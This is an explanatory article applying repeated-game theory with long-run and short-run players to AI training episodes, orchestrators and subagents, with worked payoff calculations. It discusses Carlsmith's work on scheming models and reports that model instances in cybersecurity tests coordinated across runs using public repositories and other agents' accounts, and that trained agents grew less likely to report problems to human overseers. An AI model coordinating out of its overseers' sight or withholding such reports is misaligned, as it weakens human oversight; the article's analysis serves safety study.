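# Episodic AI models and persistent orchestrators as short-run and long-run players

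## Repeated games, training episodes and orchestrators

A repeated game models a relationship in which people, firms or machines face the same decision again and again and can react to what happened before. Economists use repeated games to study price-fixing between firms, dealings between companies and their suppliers, and whether a government will keep its promises. In most of the theory, the same players stay to the end. One branch studies relationships in which only one side stays, such as a shop whose customers come and go. That branch may also describe some AI systems, because developers often train a model on separate tasks that they score one at a time, and often run a model as many short-lived workers under one longer-lived coordinator.

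### The same game, once and many times

Game theorists call the game that players face in a single round the stage game. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Repeated Games*, a chapter of lecture notes, takes as its main example the prisoner's dilemma, with these payoffs (the row player's comes first):

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **Defect** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

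A best response is the action with the highest payoff for a player, given what it expects the others to do. In this prisoner's dilemma, defecting is always the best response, because it yields 6 rather than 5 if the other player cooperates and 1 rather than 0 if the other player defects. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing only its own. The only Nash equilibrium here is mutual defection, which gives each player 1, even though mutual cooperation would give each 5.

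Playing the game ten times, or a thousand, does not help if both players know which round is the last. In that round there is no future to protect, so both defect whatever has gone before. The round before it then has nothing riding on it either, and the reasoning runs back to the start. MIT OpenCourseWare states this as a general theorem for stage games with a single equilibrium. (It can fail when the stage game has several. Two rounds may then be enough for some cooperation, since the players can settle on a good equilibrium in the last round if the first went well and on a bad one if it did not.)

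Matters change when the game has no last round. Let the discount factor, δ, be a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a payoff in the next round counts against the same payoff now. Suppose that both players follow a strategy known as "grim": cooperate until somebody defects, then defect for ever. With δ = 1/2, a player who keeps cooperating gets 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + …, which comes to 10. A player who defects today gets 6 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which comes to 7. For any δ, cooperation holds when

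5/(1 − δ) ≥ 6 + δ/(1 − δ), that is, when δ ≥ 1/5.

Defecting gains a player 1 today but loses 4 in every later round, so even a fairly impatient player will cooperate. A very impatient player will defect if, for example, δ = 1/10, where cooperating yields a total of about 5.6 and defecting about 6.1.

The threat is also credible, because once someone has defected, each player expects the other to keep defecting, and defecting is the best reply to that. Wolitzky (2024), in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, lists such credibility among the requirements for cooperation, along with patience and enough information about past actions for rewards and punishments to depend on them. The need for information is easy to overlook in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player sees what the other did.

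Patient players can sustain nearly any outcome in this way. Economists call this result the folk theorem because it was widely known before anyone published it. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proved a version for players who discount the future. Suppose the players could reach certain average payoffs through some pattern of play, and each player's payoff is above the lowest level to which the others could hold it down. If the players are patient enough, some equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game delivers those payoffs. With more than two players, the proof needs an extra technical condition. In the prisoner's dilemma, the lowest level to which the other player can hold a player down is 1, because a player can always secure that much by defecting every time.

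The theorem allows many equilibria but gives very little basis for predicting which one players will reach. Patient players can sustain mutual cooperation in equilibrium, but they can also sustain endless mutual defection, or an average payoff of 2 each by cooperating about a quarter of the time.

### One side stays and the other leaves

All of this assumes that both players care about payoffs in later rounds. *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin, 1990) studies games in which some players do not. A long-run player takes part in every round and values later payoffs. A short-run player acts in one round and cares only about its payoff in that round. Promises and threats about later rounds therefore don't affect its choice, and it always chooses the action with the highest payoff in the current round, given what it expects the others to do. This rule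 is the best-response constraint.

A shop and its one-time customers show how much room the constraint leaves. In an example from Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, a firm chooses between high and low effort while a customer chooses between a customised and a standard product. The firm's payoff comes first:

| | Customised product | Standard product |
|---|---|---|
| **High effort** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
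| **Low effort** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Low effort earns the shop 1 more in the current round, whatever the customer orders. If the customer thinks the chance of high effort is *p*, the customised product is worth 3*p* to the customer and the standard one 1 + *p*, so the customer orders the customised product only if *p* is at least 1/2. If they meet only once, the shop chooses low effort, the customer expects this and orders the standard product, and each gets 1.

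Now suppose the shop serves a new customer every day, and each customer can see how it treated the earlier ones. Customers order the customised product as long as the shop has never slacked, and the standard product ever after if it has. A shop that keeps up its effort earns 2 a day, while one that slacks earns 3 that day and 1 on every later day. Keeping up its effort is the better plan if 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 1/2. Each customer considers only that day's purchase, but the customised product is the better choice only because the shop cares about its future earnings.

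In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a short-run player does better by defecting whatever it expects its partner to do, so a patient partner cannot create any expectation that would make cooperation worthwhile. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that the short-run players defect in every round, and the long-run player therefore defects too. They also show that changing the order of moves can sustain cooperation. If the short-run player moves first and the long-run player responds within the same round, the long-run player can punish defection before the short-run player leaves. The short-run player then cooperates to protect its payoff in that round, and the long-run player cooperates to protect its future payoffs.

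Manea's lecture slides, *Reputation*, define a short-run player as either a series of one-period players or a single very impatient one, and the mathematics is the same for both. *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) applies a similar idea to one person, whose decisions it treats as a game between a patient self and a series of impulsive selves that each act in a single period. All the selves have the same present tastes and differ only in how much they value the future. The patient self can change what the current impulsive self wants, but doing so reduces utility.

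### Episodes, calls and subagents

Current AI systems can be compared to short-run players because of both how developers train models and how they run them.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score. The system that learns has a policy: a rule that gives, for each situation it may observe, the probability of each action it could take. In a language model the policy is the network itself, and its actions are the pieces of text it produces. The model attempts a task, a grader or an automatic test assigns reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions which led to more reward than usual become more likely. An episode is the stretch of behaviour over which the algorithm adds up reward when it makes this adjustment. If *r* stands for reward and *T* for the last step of the episode, an action at step *t* gets credit for

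*r*ₜ + *r*ₜ₊₁ + … + *r*_T

and for nothing after that. (Many algorithms also shrink the later terms with a discount factor of their own.)

The sum stops at *T* even if the action's effects continue after it. For example, a coding model might be able to leave a helpful note in a shared folder that lowers its score in the current episode by 1 point but raises the score of the next episode by 10. The algorithm then credits writing the note with a loss of 1. The 10 points are added to the next episode's sum, where they count in favour of whatever the model did in that episode, such as reading the note. All else equal, this training discourages writing notes and encourages reading them. For questions about what passes between episodes, a whole episode therefore counts as one round, however many actions it contains. This calculation shows only what training gives credit for, and a trained model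 might still care about what happens after the episode ends.

The second feature is memory. A stateless call is one run of a model that processes only the text it is given and keeps nothing afterwards. Anthropic describes the programming interface to its Claude models as stateless by default, so a program has to resend the whole conversation with each request to continue it. Each reply therefore comes from a separate run, which is given a transcript that something else has stored, although the user seems to be talking to one partner with a memory.

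Developers build larger systems out of such runs. In a common arrangement, one component, the orchestrator, splits up a task, starts other model instances to do the parts, and accepts or rejects what they return. The system discards each of these instances, called subagents, once it has reported back. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that needs one fact about an order. A subagent reads an order history of more than 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), returns a summary of 50 to 100 tokens, and is discarded along with the rest of what it read.

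Anthropic's own research tool works this way on a larger scale. According to *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a lead agent first saves its plan to a memory store, because the system cuts off its working text beyond 200,000 tokens. It then starts several subagents, waits while each searches the web separately, reads their findings and decides whether to start more. In the version Anthropic describes, the subagents could not coordinate with each other, and the lead agent could not steer them once they had started.

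Information can still pass from one short-lived instance to the next if something carries it. In sample code from Anthropic, a program starts a coding agent and then has a second agent test the result. If the tests fail, the program starts a new coding agent and adds a description of the failure to its instructions. The new agent has no memory of the earlier attempt but acts on a record of it, much as a new customer acts on what earlier customers found. Some teams of agents are much larger. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports on 1,000 agents that used a shared database to reproduce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

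An orchestrator usually treats a subagent as a tool, giving it a prompt and getting back a result. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) finds that agents work together efficiently this way, but stumble when they have to deal with each other as long-lived peers with their own goals. Current models therefore do best when the orchestrator persists and the subagent does not.

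### Two questions about short-lived models

Short-sightedness may not stop separate episodes from coordinating, though a developer might hope it would. A model that cares only about its current episode has no reason of its own to give up reward now so that a later copy can do something the developer would not want, and no later copy can do anything for it in return. But the shop's customers are just as short-sighted, and they take part in an arrangement that spans many rounds.

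Agents in separate runs have already coordinated with each other. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. During cybersecurity tests, instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs, and used accounts that other agents had created. The incident shows that the means of coordination can remain in place after a run ends. However, these were test runs rather than training episodes, and the incident does not show whether any instance cared about what happened after its own run ended.

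The other question is what a persistent component could make short-lived ones do. A persistent component is anything that outlasts an episode and can affect later ones, such as an orchestrator, a memory file, the training process or a developer. To be a long-run player, it must also value what happens in later rounds. A memory file persists but has no preferences, and an orchestrator whose training rewarded it for single tasks may value later rounds as little as the subagents it directs do.

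## Working out which parts of an AI system are long-run players

An orchestrator can be a long-run player for one question and a short-run player for another, so the first step is to decide what counts as a round. Suppose an orchestrator handles one software task at a time and, during each task, starts ten subagents one after another. If the question is what the orchestrator can get the subagents to do, each subagent's job is a round. The orchestrator takes part in all ten rounds, and if its score depends on the finished software, it has a stake in all ten. If the question is whether one task can affect the next, each whole task is a round, and the same orchestrator may have a stake only in the current one.

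### Information can carry over without payoff

Two different things can pass from one round to the next. Information carries over if a component can see, when it acts, something about what happened earlier. Payoff carries over if results in later rounds count towards how well the component does. The two are easy to confuse, perhaps because a shopkeeper who remembers yesterday's customers also expects to live off tomorrow's. Developers of AI systems can supply either one without the other:

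| | Later payoffs count | Later payoffs do not count |
|---|---|---|
| **Sees earlier rounds** | An agent with a notes file, whose training adds up its score over a month of tasks | An orchestrator with a memory file, whose training episode ends with each task |
| **Does not see earlier rounds** | A model that starts every task blank, but whose training adds up its score over a month of tasks | A stateless call that translates one document |

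A memory file alone does not make an orchestrator a long-run player. Suppose an orchestrator runs the shop from the earlier example, and each day is one training episode. Keeping up its effort was worthwhile for the shop only if δ was at least 1/2, but training that counts only the current day's rewards sets δ between days to 0. Low effort then gives a higher payoff, whatever the memory file contains. The orchestrator is in the same position as the shop's customers, who also knew the past but had no stake in the future.

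In *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested how well various models act as orchestrators that create subagents as they go. They then extracted useful skills, tricks and descriptions of the available models from the records of past runs, and put these into the orchestrator's context for new tasks. This improved performance on several kinds of task. The procedure passed information from earlier runs to later ones but gave the earlier runs no stake in the later runs' payoffs.

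A model may be trained with rewards that depend on later tasks, yet start each task with no memory of earlier ones. Such a model has a reason to leave things in good order for later, but it cannot reward or punish anyone for past behaviour that it cannot see. It may still have to protect a reputation, because the other side may keep a record even if the model does not. The information available to each component therefore needs to be assessed separately.

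Training also carries information forward in the weights, the numbers inside the network that it adjusts. A model trained on yesterday's tasks may act differently today, even if nobody saved any notes.

### What payoff means for a model

Economists can usually treat profit as what a firm receives, what it aims for and what keeps it in business. For an AI model, these can be different things, and each can have its own time horizon.

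**Training reward** is the score that a training algorithm uses to update the weights. It is the easiest of the three to examine, because the developer chose the algorithm. It is absent in ordinary deployment, where developers keep the weights frozen. A test suite may still pass or fail a deployed coding model's work, but the result does not change the model, which may or may not see it.

**The model's own aims** are whatever the trained model is disposed to pursue, and they can cover a longer period than the reward that produced them. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether models might fake good behaviour during training, Carlsmith imagines a model trained to collect as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes. It might learn to want coins within ten minutes, or to want coins over all time. Both aims could earn the same reward, and training might produce the second because it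 is simpler in some way. Carlsmith compares this to evolution, which has run for only a few billion years but has produced some people who care about what happens in a trillion years.

**Selection** is when people keep, copy or replace a model, or the prompts and programs around it. A company might freeze a support model's weights, run it for three months, and then renew or replace it based on how many customers stayed. Each conversation can then affect the decision at the end of the three months, even though no training reward passes from one conversation to another.

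The best-response constraint describes how a player chooses, so the payoff that matters in a deployed system is the one the model itself pursues. The support model is a short-run player if it aims only to satisfy the person in the current chat, even though the company judges it by the quarter. It would be a long-run player if it aimed to keep customers for years, even though it will never receive any reward. Training reward and selection help explain where a model's aims came from, but they are inconclusive evidence of what those aims are, so we also need to test its behaviour.

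If the goal is instead to predict how training will change a model's behavior, training reward is the right payoff, because an update makes better-rewarded actions more likely whether or not the model wants reward.

### Where a training episode really ends

Even the horizon of training reward can be hard to determine. Developers usually call some natural unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, an episode. Carlsmith calls this the intuitive episode. The incentivized episode is the period after an action over which training directly pushes the model to care about consequences, because those consequences influence the updates. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode may be far shorter than six months, but it cannot be longer, because nothing that happens after 1 July can affect an update.

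The period over which a model is rewarded often matches the natural unit of work. Developers tend to give reward at the end of that unit and reset the environment before the next one, so actions in one unit have no obvious way to affect another. When actions can affect later units, someone has to check whether the two still match.

Carlsmith's test case is a prisoner's dilemma between days. Each day an agent can take 1 unit of reward for itself or give 10 to the next day's agent. An agent that always gives receives 10 a day from the second day on, while one that always takes receives 1 a day. It may seem that training must favour giving, since the model's choices affect its reward over the whole run.

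This reasoning fails for the simplest policy-gradient algorithms, which raise the probability of actions that earned more reward. If yesterday's agent gave, today's agent gets 11 by taking and 10 by giving. If yesterday's agent took, today's agent gets 1 by taking and 0 by giving. Taking is better by 1 either way and, as with the earlier example of a note in a shared folder, the update gives no credit to the choice that made today a good day. Carlsmith, who consulted several researchers on this point, raises a doubt about agents that cannot tell which kind of day they are in. Such an agent might expect a reward of about 5 or 6, so everything it does on a good day looks better than expected and gets reinforced. But it is as likely to give on a bad day as on a good one, so the boosts cancel on average and taking keeps its advantage of 1.

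Other kinds of training do reach across the boundary:

- **Q-learning** keeps a running estimate of how much each action earns. If an agent gives on most days, most of its giving happens on days when it has also received 10, so giving looks profitable. Carlsmith cites experiments by Krueger and colleagues (2020) in which some Q-learning agents cooperated almost 90% of the time, while others learned to defect. The algorithm ignored reward from later days in both cases.
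- **Next-token prediction**, the first stage of training for most language models, scores one token at a time. But the network can reuse work that it did at one token when it predicts later ones, and training encourages it to do work of this kind. Anyone who called each prediction an episode would wrongly conclude that training never pushes the model to prepare for later tokens.
- **Selection on top of training** can favour sacrifices that the inner algorithm does not. Carlsmith imagines 1,000 agents that each play 100 games of *StarCraft*, with updates along the way, after which the developer keeps the agent that does best in the last game. An agent that gave up points in early games to do better in the last would have an advantage. Carlsmith expects such outer loops often to be weaker than the direct updates, and he thinks the loosest of them, such as researchers keeping whichever methods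 work, are weak enough to ignore.

The period over which an algorithm adds up reward is therefore a good first guess at the incentivized episode. To improve on it, one can list everything that lies on a causal path from the agent's action to its reward, which is how a reader's comment under Carlsmith's text defines an episode. For an algorithm that credits each day separately, the list should include only paths to reward that the algorithm credits to that action, so the shared-folder note would not be on it.

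Training can also teach a model to look further ahead than the incentivized episode. Suppose a grader scores code today by predicting how easy it will be to maintain next year. The training updates depend on that prediction and not on next year's events, so Carlsmith counts the incentivized episode as short. But if the predictions are accurate enough, the policy that scores best may be one that aims to write code that will stay easy to maintain. A developer who wants short-run players should therefore check what graders reward as well as when they reward it.

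### Frozen subagents in Kimi K2.5

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report by the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot, gives enough detail to apply these distinctions. Kimi's announcement of the model describes swarms of up to 100 subagents that take up to 1,500 coordinated steps. The team trained the orchestrator with a method it calls parallel-agent reinforcement learning.

One episode covers one task, which the team divides into stages. In each stage the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or starts a group of subagents that work at the same time. These subagents run on fixed copies of the model from earlier in its development. Training updates only the orchestrator and treats the subagents' reports as observations from the environment, much like the results of a web search. The orchestrator's reward is

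*r* = λ₁ *r*_parallel + λ₂ *r*_finish + *r*_perf.

Here *r*_perf measures how well the whole task went. *r*_parallel rewards starting subagents, because an untrained orchestrator may settle into working alone. That creates an incentive to start subagents needlessly, so *r*_finish rewards the share of subtasks that subagents complete. The team reduced the weights λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over the course of training, leaving only *r*_perf.

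The orchestrator receives all of this reward, including the part that depends on the subagents finishing their work. A subagent in this training is therefore a fixed strategy, not a player with incentives. A fixed strategy can still respond differently to different prompts, so a stern instruction may get better work than a vague one. But the subagent does not learn from the consequences, so the orchestrator cannot motivate it to work harder by accepting or rejecting its reports. The orchestrator learns which requests get good results from a subagent that never changes.

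The orchestrator has a stake in every stage of its task because the reward for each of its decisions depends on the final result. It is therefore a long-run player in a game that ends with the task if each stage is a round, but if each task is a round, the published reward gives it no stake in the next one.

The Kimi Team froze the subagents for practical reasons. Whether the final answer is correct does not show which subagents did well, so it is hard to know which of them to reinforce. Training all the agents at once can also be unstable. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 84 works on or related to training teams of language models, describes freezing the subagents as the cheapest arrangement and the most common in practice.

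The subagents may not stay so simple after training. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Coordination* that a developer may later use the updated model in both roles. The subagents would then run on weights trained with rewards for managing a whole task, and they might bring some of the orchestrator's aims to their smaller jobs.

### When training updates the subagents too

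Other developers train the whole team, and they differ over whose reward each member receives. In *Avalon-M1*, by Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), a "CEO" agent hires up to eight specialists, all of which run on the same weights. The agents share files and a message board, and an episode can last more than five hours. Training uses the simplest rule, giving every token that any agent writes the same credit, based on the whole organisation's reward, without estimating what each agent contributed.

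Wu and colleagues object that this rule reinforces misleading reports whenever the team succeeds anyway, and discourages useful ones whenever it fails. They start from the team's advantage, which measures how much better one attempt did than other attempts at the same question. A second model then judges whether each subagent's report was helpful, neutral or harmful, without seeing the team's final answer. If *A* is the team's advantage, the subagent's share before scaling is

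- max(*A*, 0) for a helpful report,
- *A* for a neutral report,
- min(*A*, 0) for a harmful report.

After a failure with *A* = −1, a subagent that sent a helpful report gets 0 and the others get −1. After a success with *A* = 1, a subagent that sent a harmful report gets 0 and the others get 1. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, this rule raised accuracy by 2.49 percentage points over training with undivided team credit.

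In *Stronger-MAS* (2025), each agent receives α times the team's reward plus a reward for its own role. For a pair of agents that write and test code, the team's reward is the share of trusted tests that the program passes.

| Scheme | Whom training updates | Reward that a subagent or specialist receives | Its place in the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kimi K2.5* | Orchestrator only | None | Fixed strategy |
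| Zarov and colleagues | Everyone | The whole team's | Teammate with the same payoff |
| Wu and colleagues | Everyone | The team's, filtered by the judged value of its report | Teammate that escapes some shared gains and losses |
| *Stronger-MAS* | Everyone | A weighted share of the team's, plus its own | Player with partly separate interests |

A subagent's lifespan is a poor guide to its horizon. In Wu and colleagues' scheme, a subagent's work ends when it hands in its report, but the credit for that report depends on the team's final answer, which comes later. Within a task, training therefore pushes the subagent to act in ways that improve results produced after its work ends. It would fit the definition of a short-run player more closely if its reward depended only on its own subtask.

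The rule for sharing reward also affects what an orchestrator needs to enforce. Agents with the same payoff can still misunderstand each other or duplicate work, but none gains by acting against the team. Threats and promises matter more when agents have individual rewards, as they can in *Stronger-MAS*.

These facts are only about training reward. Zarov and colleagues tested their model's behavior as training went on and found that it almost always refused to take harmful actions. But in two of three scenarios, its agents became less likely to report problems to human overseers. The researchers suspect this happened because training never rewarded such reports, though they did not isolate the cause.

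### Current products

For most commercial systems, outsiders can trace how information moves but not how the models were trained. Zhang finds that public material on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code describes how agents run in parallel and how a lead agent assigns work, but not whether either company trains its models to coordinate. In one Anthropic project that Zhang cites, sixteen instances of Claude wrote a C compiler over roughly 2,000 sessions. This shows that many short sessions can contribute to one long project, but not what the model in any session was trained to value.

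The team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much an outsider can work out about which parts of a system are long-run players. According to Martin, one agent led and 999 helped, each in its own sandbox (a sealed-off virtual computer). The lead split up the problem and assigned the parts. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and log finished work, and a grader checked each proof they submitted to a common code repository. The run took 28.7 hours.

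If each assignment is a round, the database and the repository both carried information between rounds, but like a memory file, neither is a player. Martin describes no updates to the weights during the run, so there was no training reward, and the grader's verdicts were information about which proofs worked. The lead is the natural candidate for a long-run player because its instructions covered the whole project, though it knew that the run would end. The program around it also sent it 19 automatic reminders of the time left, each encouraging it to keep going, so its persistence is weak evidence that it cared about the later stages unprompted.

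The people running the project had a longer horizon than any of the agents. When agents in an earlier attempt at the theorem lost track of the state of the work, the developers moved them to a new platform. In the later experiments, more than half of the runs with 100 agents on a single machine had to stop or restart, and the developers gave each agent its own machine. The developers were long-run players because they saw the results of one run, cared about the next and changed the system in between.

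### A checklist for assigning horizons

1. **Choose the round.** Use one subtask to study what an orchestrator can get from its subagents, and one whole task or episode to study links between tasks.
2. **List what outlasts a round.** Include memory files, databases, weights, the training process and the developers, as well as the agents.
3. **Trace the information.** For each component that makes choices, write down what it can see of earlier rounds when it acts.
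4. **Find out whose weights training updates.** Treat a component with frozen weights as a fixed strategy when predicting the results of that training. In deployment, ask instead what it pursues.
5. **Find the last reward that counts.** For each component that training updates, work out the latest result that can affect the credit for an action. Check for team rewards, selection between versions, and graders who reward long-term thinking.
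6. **Look for evidence of the model's own aims.** A model may care about less than its training rewarded, or about more, including reward that goes to other copies of itself.
7. **Assign the horizon.** Call a component a long-run player only if it takes part in later rounds and would give up something now for a better result in them. Where the evidence runs out, do the analysis both ways.

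## Calculating what a long-run player can sustain with short-run partners

Once we know which players stay and which leave, we can use a method from Fudenberg and colleagues to calculate the range of payoffs that a long-run player, one who stays, can get. The lowest payoff depends on how harshly short-run players are willing to punish. The highest depends on what they are willing to do for the long-run player and on how much they can see of its past choices.

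### Why the order of moves matters

In the prisoner's dilemma, short-run players will cooperate if they move first and the long-run player can punish them before they leave. With the same payoffs as before, a short-run player who expects the long-run player to copy its move gets 5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. The threat is credible because defecting is the long-run player's best reply to a defection. The long-run player could get 6 by defecting against a partner who has just cooperated, but if all later partners would then defect, it does better to cooperate as long as δ is at least 1/5, the same threshold as between two long-run players.

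A short-run player who moves second will defect, just as it does when both players move at once. It knows what the long-run player has done, but by defecting it still gets 6 rather than 5 if the long-run player cooperated, and 1 rather than 0 if the long-run player defected. Fudenberg and colleagues note that two long-run players could cooperate under any of these orders of play.

### The set of possible profiles

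To generalise the example, we need to let players choose at random. A mixed action assigns a probability to each available action, such as 1/3 to cooperating and 2/3 to defecting. Choosing one action with certainty is a special case. A profile lists one mixed action for each player.

Fudenberg and colleagues write *B* for the set of profiles in which every short-run player's action is a best response to what all the others are doing. Long-run players don't have to best-respond, because later rewards and punishments can give them a reason to accept a lower payoff in the current round. In equilibrium, play in every round must come from *B*.

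In the shop example, high effort with a customised order is in *B*, even though the shop would earn more that day with low effort. Low effort with a customised order is not in *B*, so the shop can never count on earning 3 a day.

In the prisoner's dilemma with simultaneous moves, *B* contains only profiles in which the short-run player defects. If the long-run player moves second instead, its action for the round is a plan for replying to each possible move. Cooperating is the short-run player's best response to the plan "cooperate only with a cooperator", so *B* now includes a profile that gives both players a payoff of 5.

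### The lowest payoff

To compare a repeated game with a single round, it helps to turn a stream of payoffs into an average. If *g*₀, *g*₁, *g*₂ and so on are a long-run player's payoffs in successive rounds, its average payoff is

(1 − δ)(*g*₀ + δ*g*₁ + δ²*g*₂ + …).

A player who gets 5 in every round has an average payoff of 5, whatever δ is.

In an ordinary repeated game, the others can hold a player down to its minmax value: the lowest payoff they can force on it when it responds as well as it can. Short-run players will not do anything that costs them in the current round, even to punish. The minmax value with short-run partners therefore takes only profiles in *B* into account. With one long-run player, it is

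*v*_min = min over (α₁, α₂) in *B* of [max over *a* of *g*(*a*, α₂)],

where α₁ is the long-run player's mixed action, α₂ is what the short-run players do, and *g*(*a*, α₂) is the long-run player's payoff from action *a* against α₂.

Fudenberg and colleagues illustrate this with the following game, in which the long-run player chooses the row and its payoff comes first:

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
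| **U** | 0, 2 | 2, 3 | −2, −1 |
| **D** | −1, 2 | 1, 1 | −2, −1 |

A partner who chose R would hold the long-run player to −2. But no short-run player ever chooses R, because R gives it −1 and L always gives it 2. The worst response that a short-run player might choose is L, which holds the long-run player to 0, so *v*_min is 0. If the partner were also a long-run player, the minmax value would be −2, because the partner could accept a loss for a while to carry out a threat.

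Even L requires the long-run player to help with its own punishment. If *q* is the probability that the long-run player chooses D, L gives the partner 2 and M gives it 3 − 2*q*, so the partner chooses L only if *q* is at least 1/2. The long-run player must therefore choose D at least half the time. This gives it an average of −1/2 or less in those rounds, although it could get 0 by choosing U.

It will do this only if it gets something back later. Say δ is 0.9. The players start in a punishment phase, in which the long-run player chooses U or D with equal probability and its partners choose L. Each time it chooses D, a public lottery (a random draw that everyone sees) ends the punishment with probability 1/18. After that, everyone plays U and M for ever, which is a Nash equilibrium of the stage game and pays the long-run player 2. Its average payoff from choosing D is

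0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × (1/18) × 2 = 0.

Choosing U also gives 0, because it yields 0 now and leaves the punishment in place. The long-run player is therefore willing to mix, and its average payoff from the whole arrangement is exactly *v*_min.

Proposition 1 of the paper shows that in every Nash equilibrium, for any δ, each long-run player's average payoff is at least its own *v*_min. This is because a long-run player can always ignore the future and choose its best action for the current round. Its partners' actions come from a profile in *B*, so this gives it at least *v*_min every round. The proposition also gives a first upper limit, since the long-run players' payoffs must be an average of payoffs from profiles in *B*.

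### The highest payoff when others can check the randomizing

A long-run player may want to keep its partners guessing, as when an orchestrator inspects only some of its subagents' work. The second example in the paper is a game in which the long-run player does well only if it randomizes:

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 4, 0 | 0, 1 | −1, −100 |
| **D** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |

The long-run player wants its partners to choose L. It gets 0 if it always chooses U, because they reply with M, and also if it always chooses D, because they reply with R. But if it chooses D with probability between 1/2 and 100/101, L is a best response, because D is likely enough to make L at least as good as M while U is still likely enough to make R too risky. The long-run player does best at the lower end of that range, where U and D are equally likely. Its partners choose L, and it gets 4 half the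 time and 2 half the time, for an average of 3. No profile in *B* gives it a higher expected payoff.

Suppose that it tosses a coin, choosing U after heads and D after tails, and that everybody can inspect the coin once the round is over. After tails it is tempted to choose U anyway and get 4 instead of 2. But the others would see that it had ignored the coin, and could respond by playing D and R for ever. That is a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, and it pays the long-run player 0. Obeying the coin is the better plan if

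2(1 − δ) + 3δ ≥ 4(1 − δ), that is, when δ ≥ 2/5.

A moderately patient player can therefore sustain the full payoff of 3. This works only if the current partner chooses without seeing the coin, since a partner that saw it would choose M after heads and R after tails.

Proposition 2 gives the general result for players who can observe each other's mixed actions. If δ is close enough to 1, they can sustain any payoffs for the long-run players that are an average of payoffs from *B* and give each long-run player more than its *v*_min. The equilibrium is subgame-perfect, so no player gains by abandoning its strategy after any history, including one in which somebody has already deviated. With several long-run players, the result also requires the set of such payoffs to have as many dimensions as there are long-run players.

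The proof uses a punishment that long-run players are willing to carry out. If one of them deviates, the others hold it down to its *v*_min for a fixed number of rounds. Play then moves to a profile that gives the other long-run players a slightly higher payoff, so they have a reason to complete the punishment. The dimension condition makes it possible to reward them without rewarding the deviator. Nobody needs to punish short-run players, because they already play their best responses.

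### What hidden randomizing costs

People can usually see what someone did but not the probability with which they chose it. If the partners in the second game see only whether the long-run player chose U or D, the long-run player's highest possible payoff falls from 3 to 2, however patient it is.

To see why, let *W* be its highest average payoff in any equilibrium, and suppose that *W* is more than 2. The game that starts tomorrow is the same as the one that starts today, so the payoff from tomorrow on cannot average more than *W* either. Today's round must then pay at least *W*, which is possible only if the partner chooses L at least some of the time. The partner will choose L only if the long-run player is mixing U and D, and the long-run player will mix only if both give it the same total payoff. So *W* is also what it gets by choosing D today. But D pays at most 2 today, which means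 that

*W* ≤ 2(1 − δ) + δ*W*, and therefore *W* ≤ 2.

This contradicts the assumption that *W* was more than 2.

The loss comes from keeping the long-run player indifferent between U and D. U gives it 2 more than D in the current round, so choosing U must reduce its expected payoff from later rounds by 2. It chooses U half the time, so it loses an average of 1 per round, and its average payoff falls from 3 to 2. Being more patient does not help. With δ at 0.9, the partners could begin a permanent punishment with probability 1/9 each time they see U. The long-run player then loses 2 in every later round, a total of 20 when discounted to the round where the punishment begins. With δ at 0.99, a probability of 1/99 is enough, but the total loss is 200. In both cases, the expected loss from choosing U is 2 when discounted to the round of that choice.

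In the repeated prisoner's dilemma between two long-run players, the threat of mutual defection keeps both cooperating, and they never have to carry it out. But when a long-run player's randomizing is hidden from its short-run partners, they must sometimes punish it even though it has done exactly what the equilibrium requires. If the punishment is permanent, it is certain to start eventually.

The same reasoning gives a general upper limit. Call an action part of a player's mix if the player chooses it with positive probability. With one long-run player, the limit is

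*v*∗ = max over (α₁, α₂) in *B* of [min over *a* in the mix α₁ of *g*(*a*, α₂)].

Each profile in *B* gives the long-run player some payoff from the least profitable action it sometimes chooses, and *v*∗ is the highest of these payoffs across all profiles in *B*. Proposition 3 shows that no equilibrium with δ below 1 can give a long-run player more than its *v*∗. Proposition 4 shows that, with a single long-run player, every average payoff from *v*_min to *v*∗ is possible if δ is close enough to 1, and none outside that range is.

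The formulas give these results for the games discussed so far:

| Game | Lowest payoff, *v*_min | Highest payoff if others can check the randomizing | Highest payoff if they see only actions, *v*∗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, simultaneous moves | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, short-run player first | 1 | 5.8 | 5 |
| Shop and customers | 1 | 2.5 | 2 |
| First example (*v*_min of 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
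| Second example (coin toss) | 0 | 3 | 2 |

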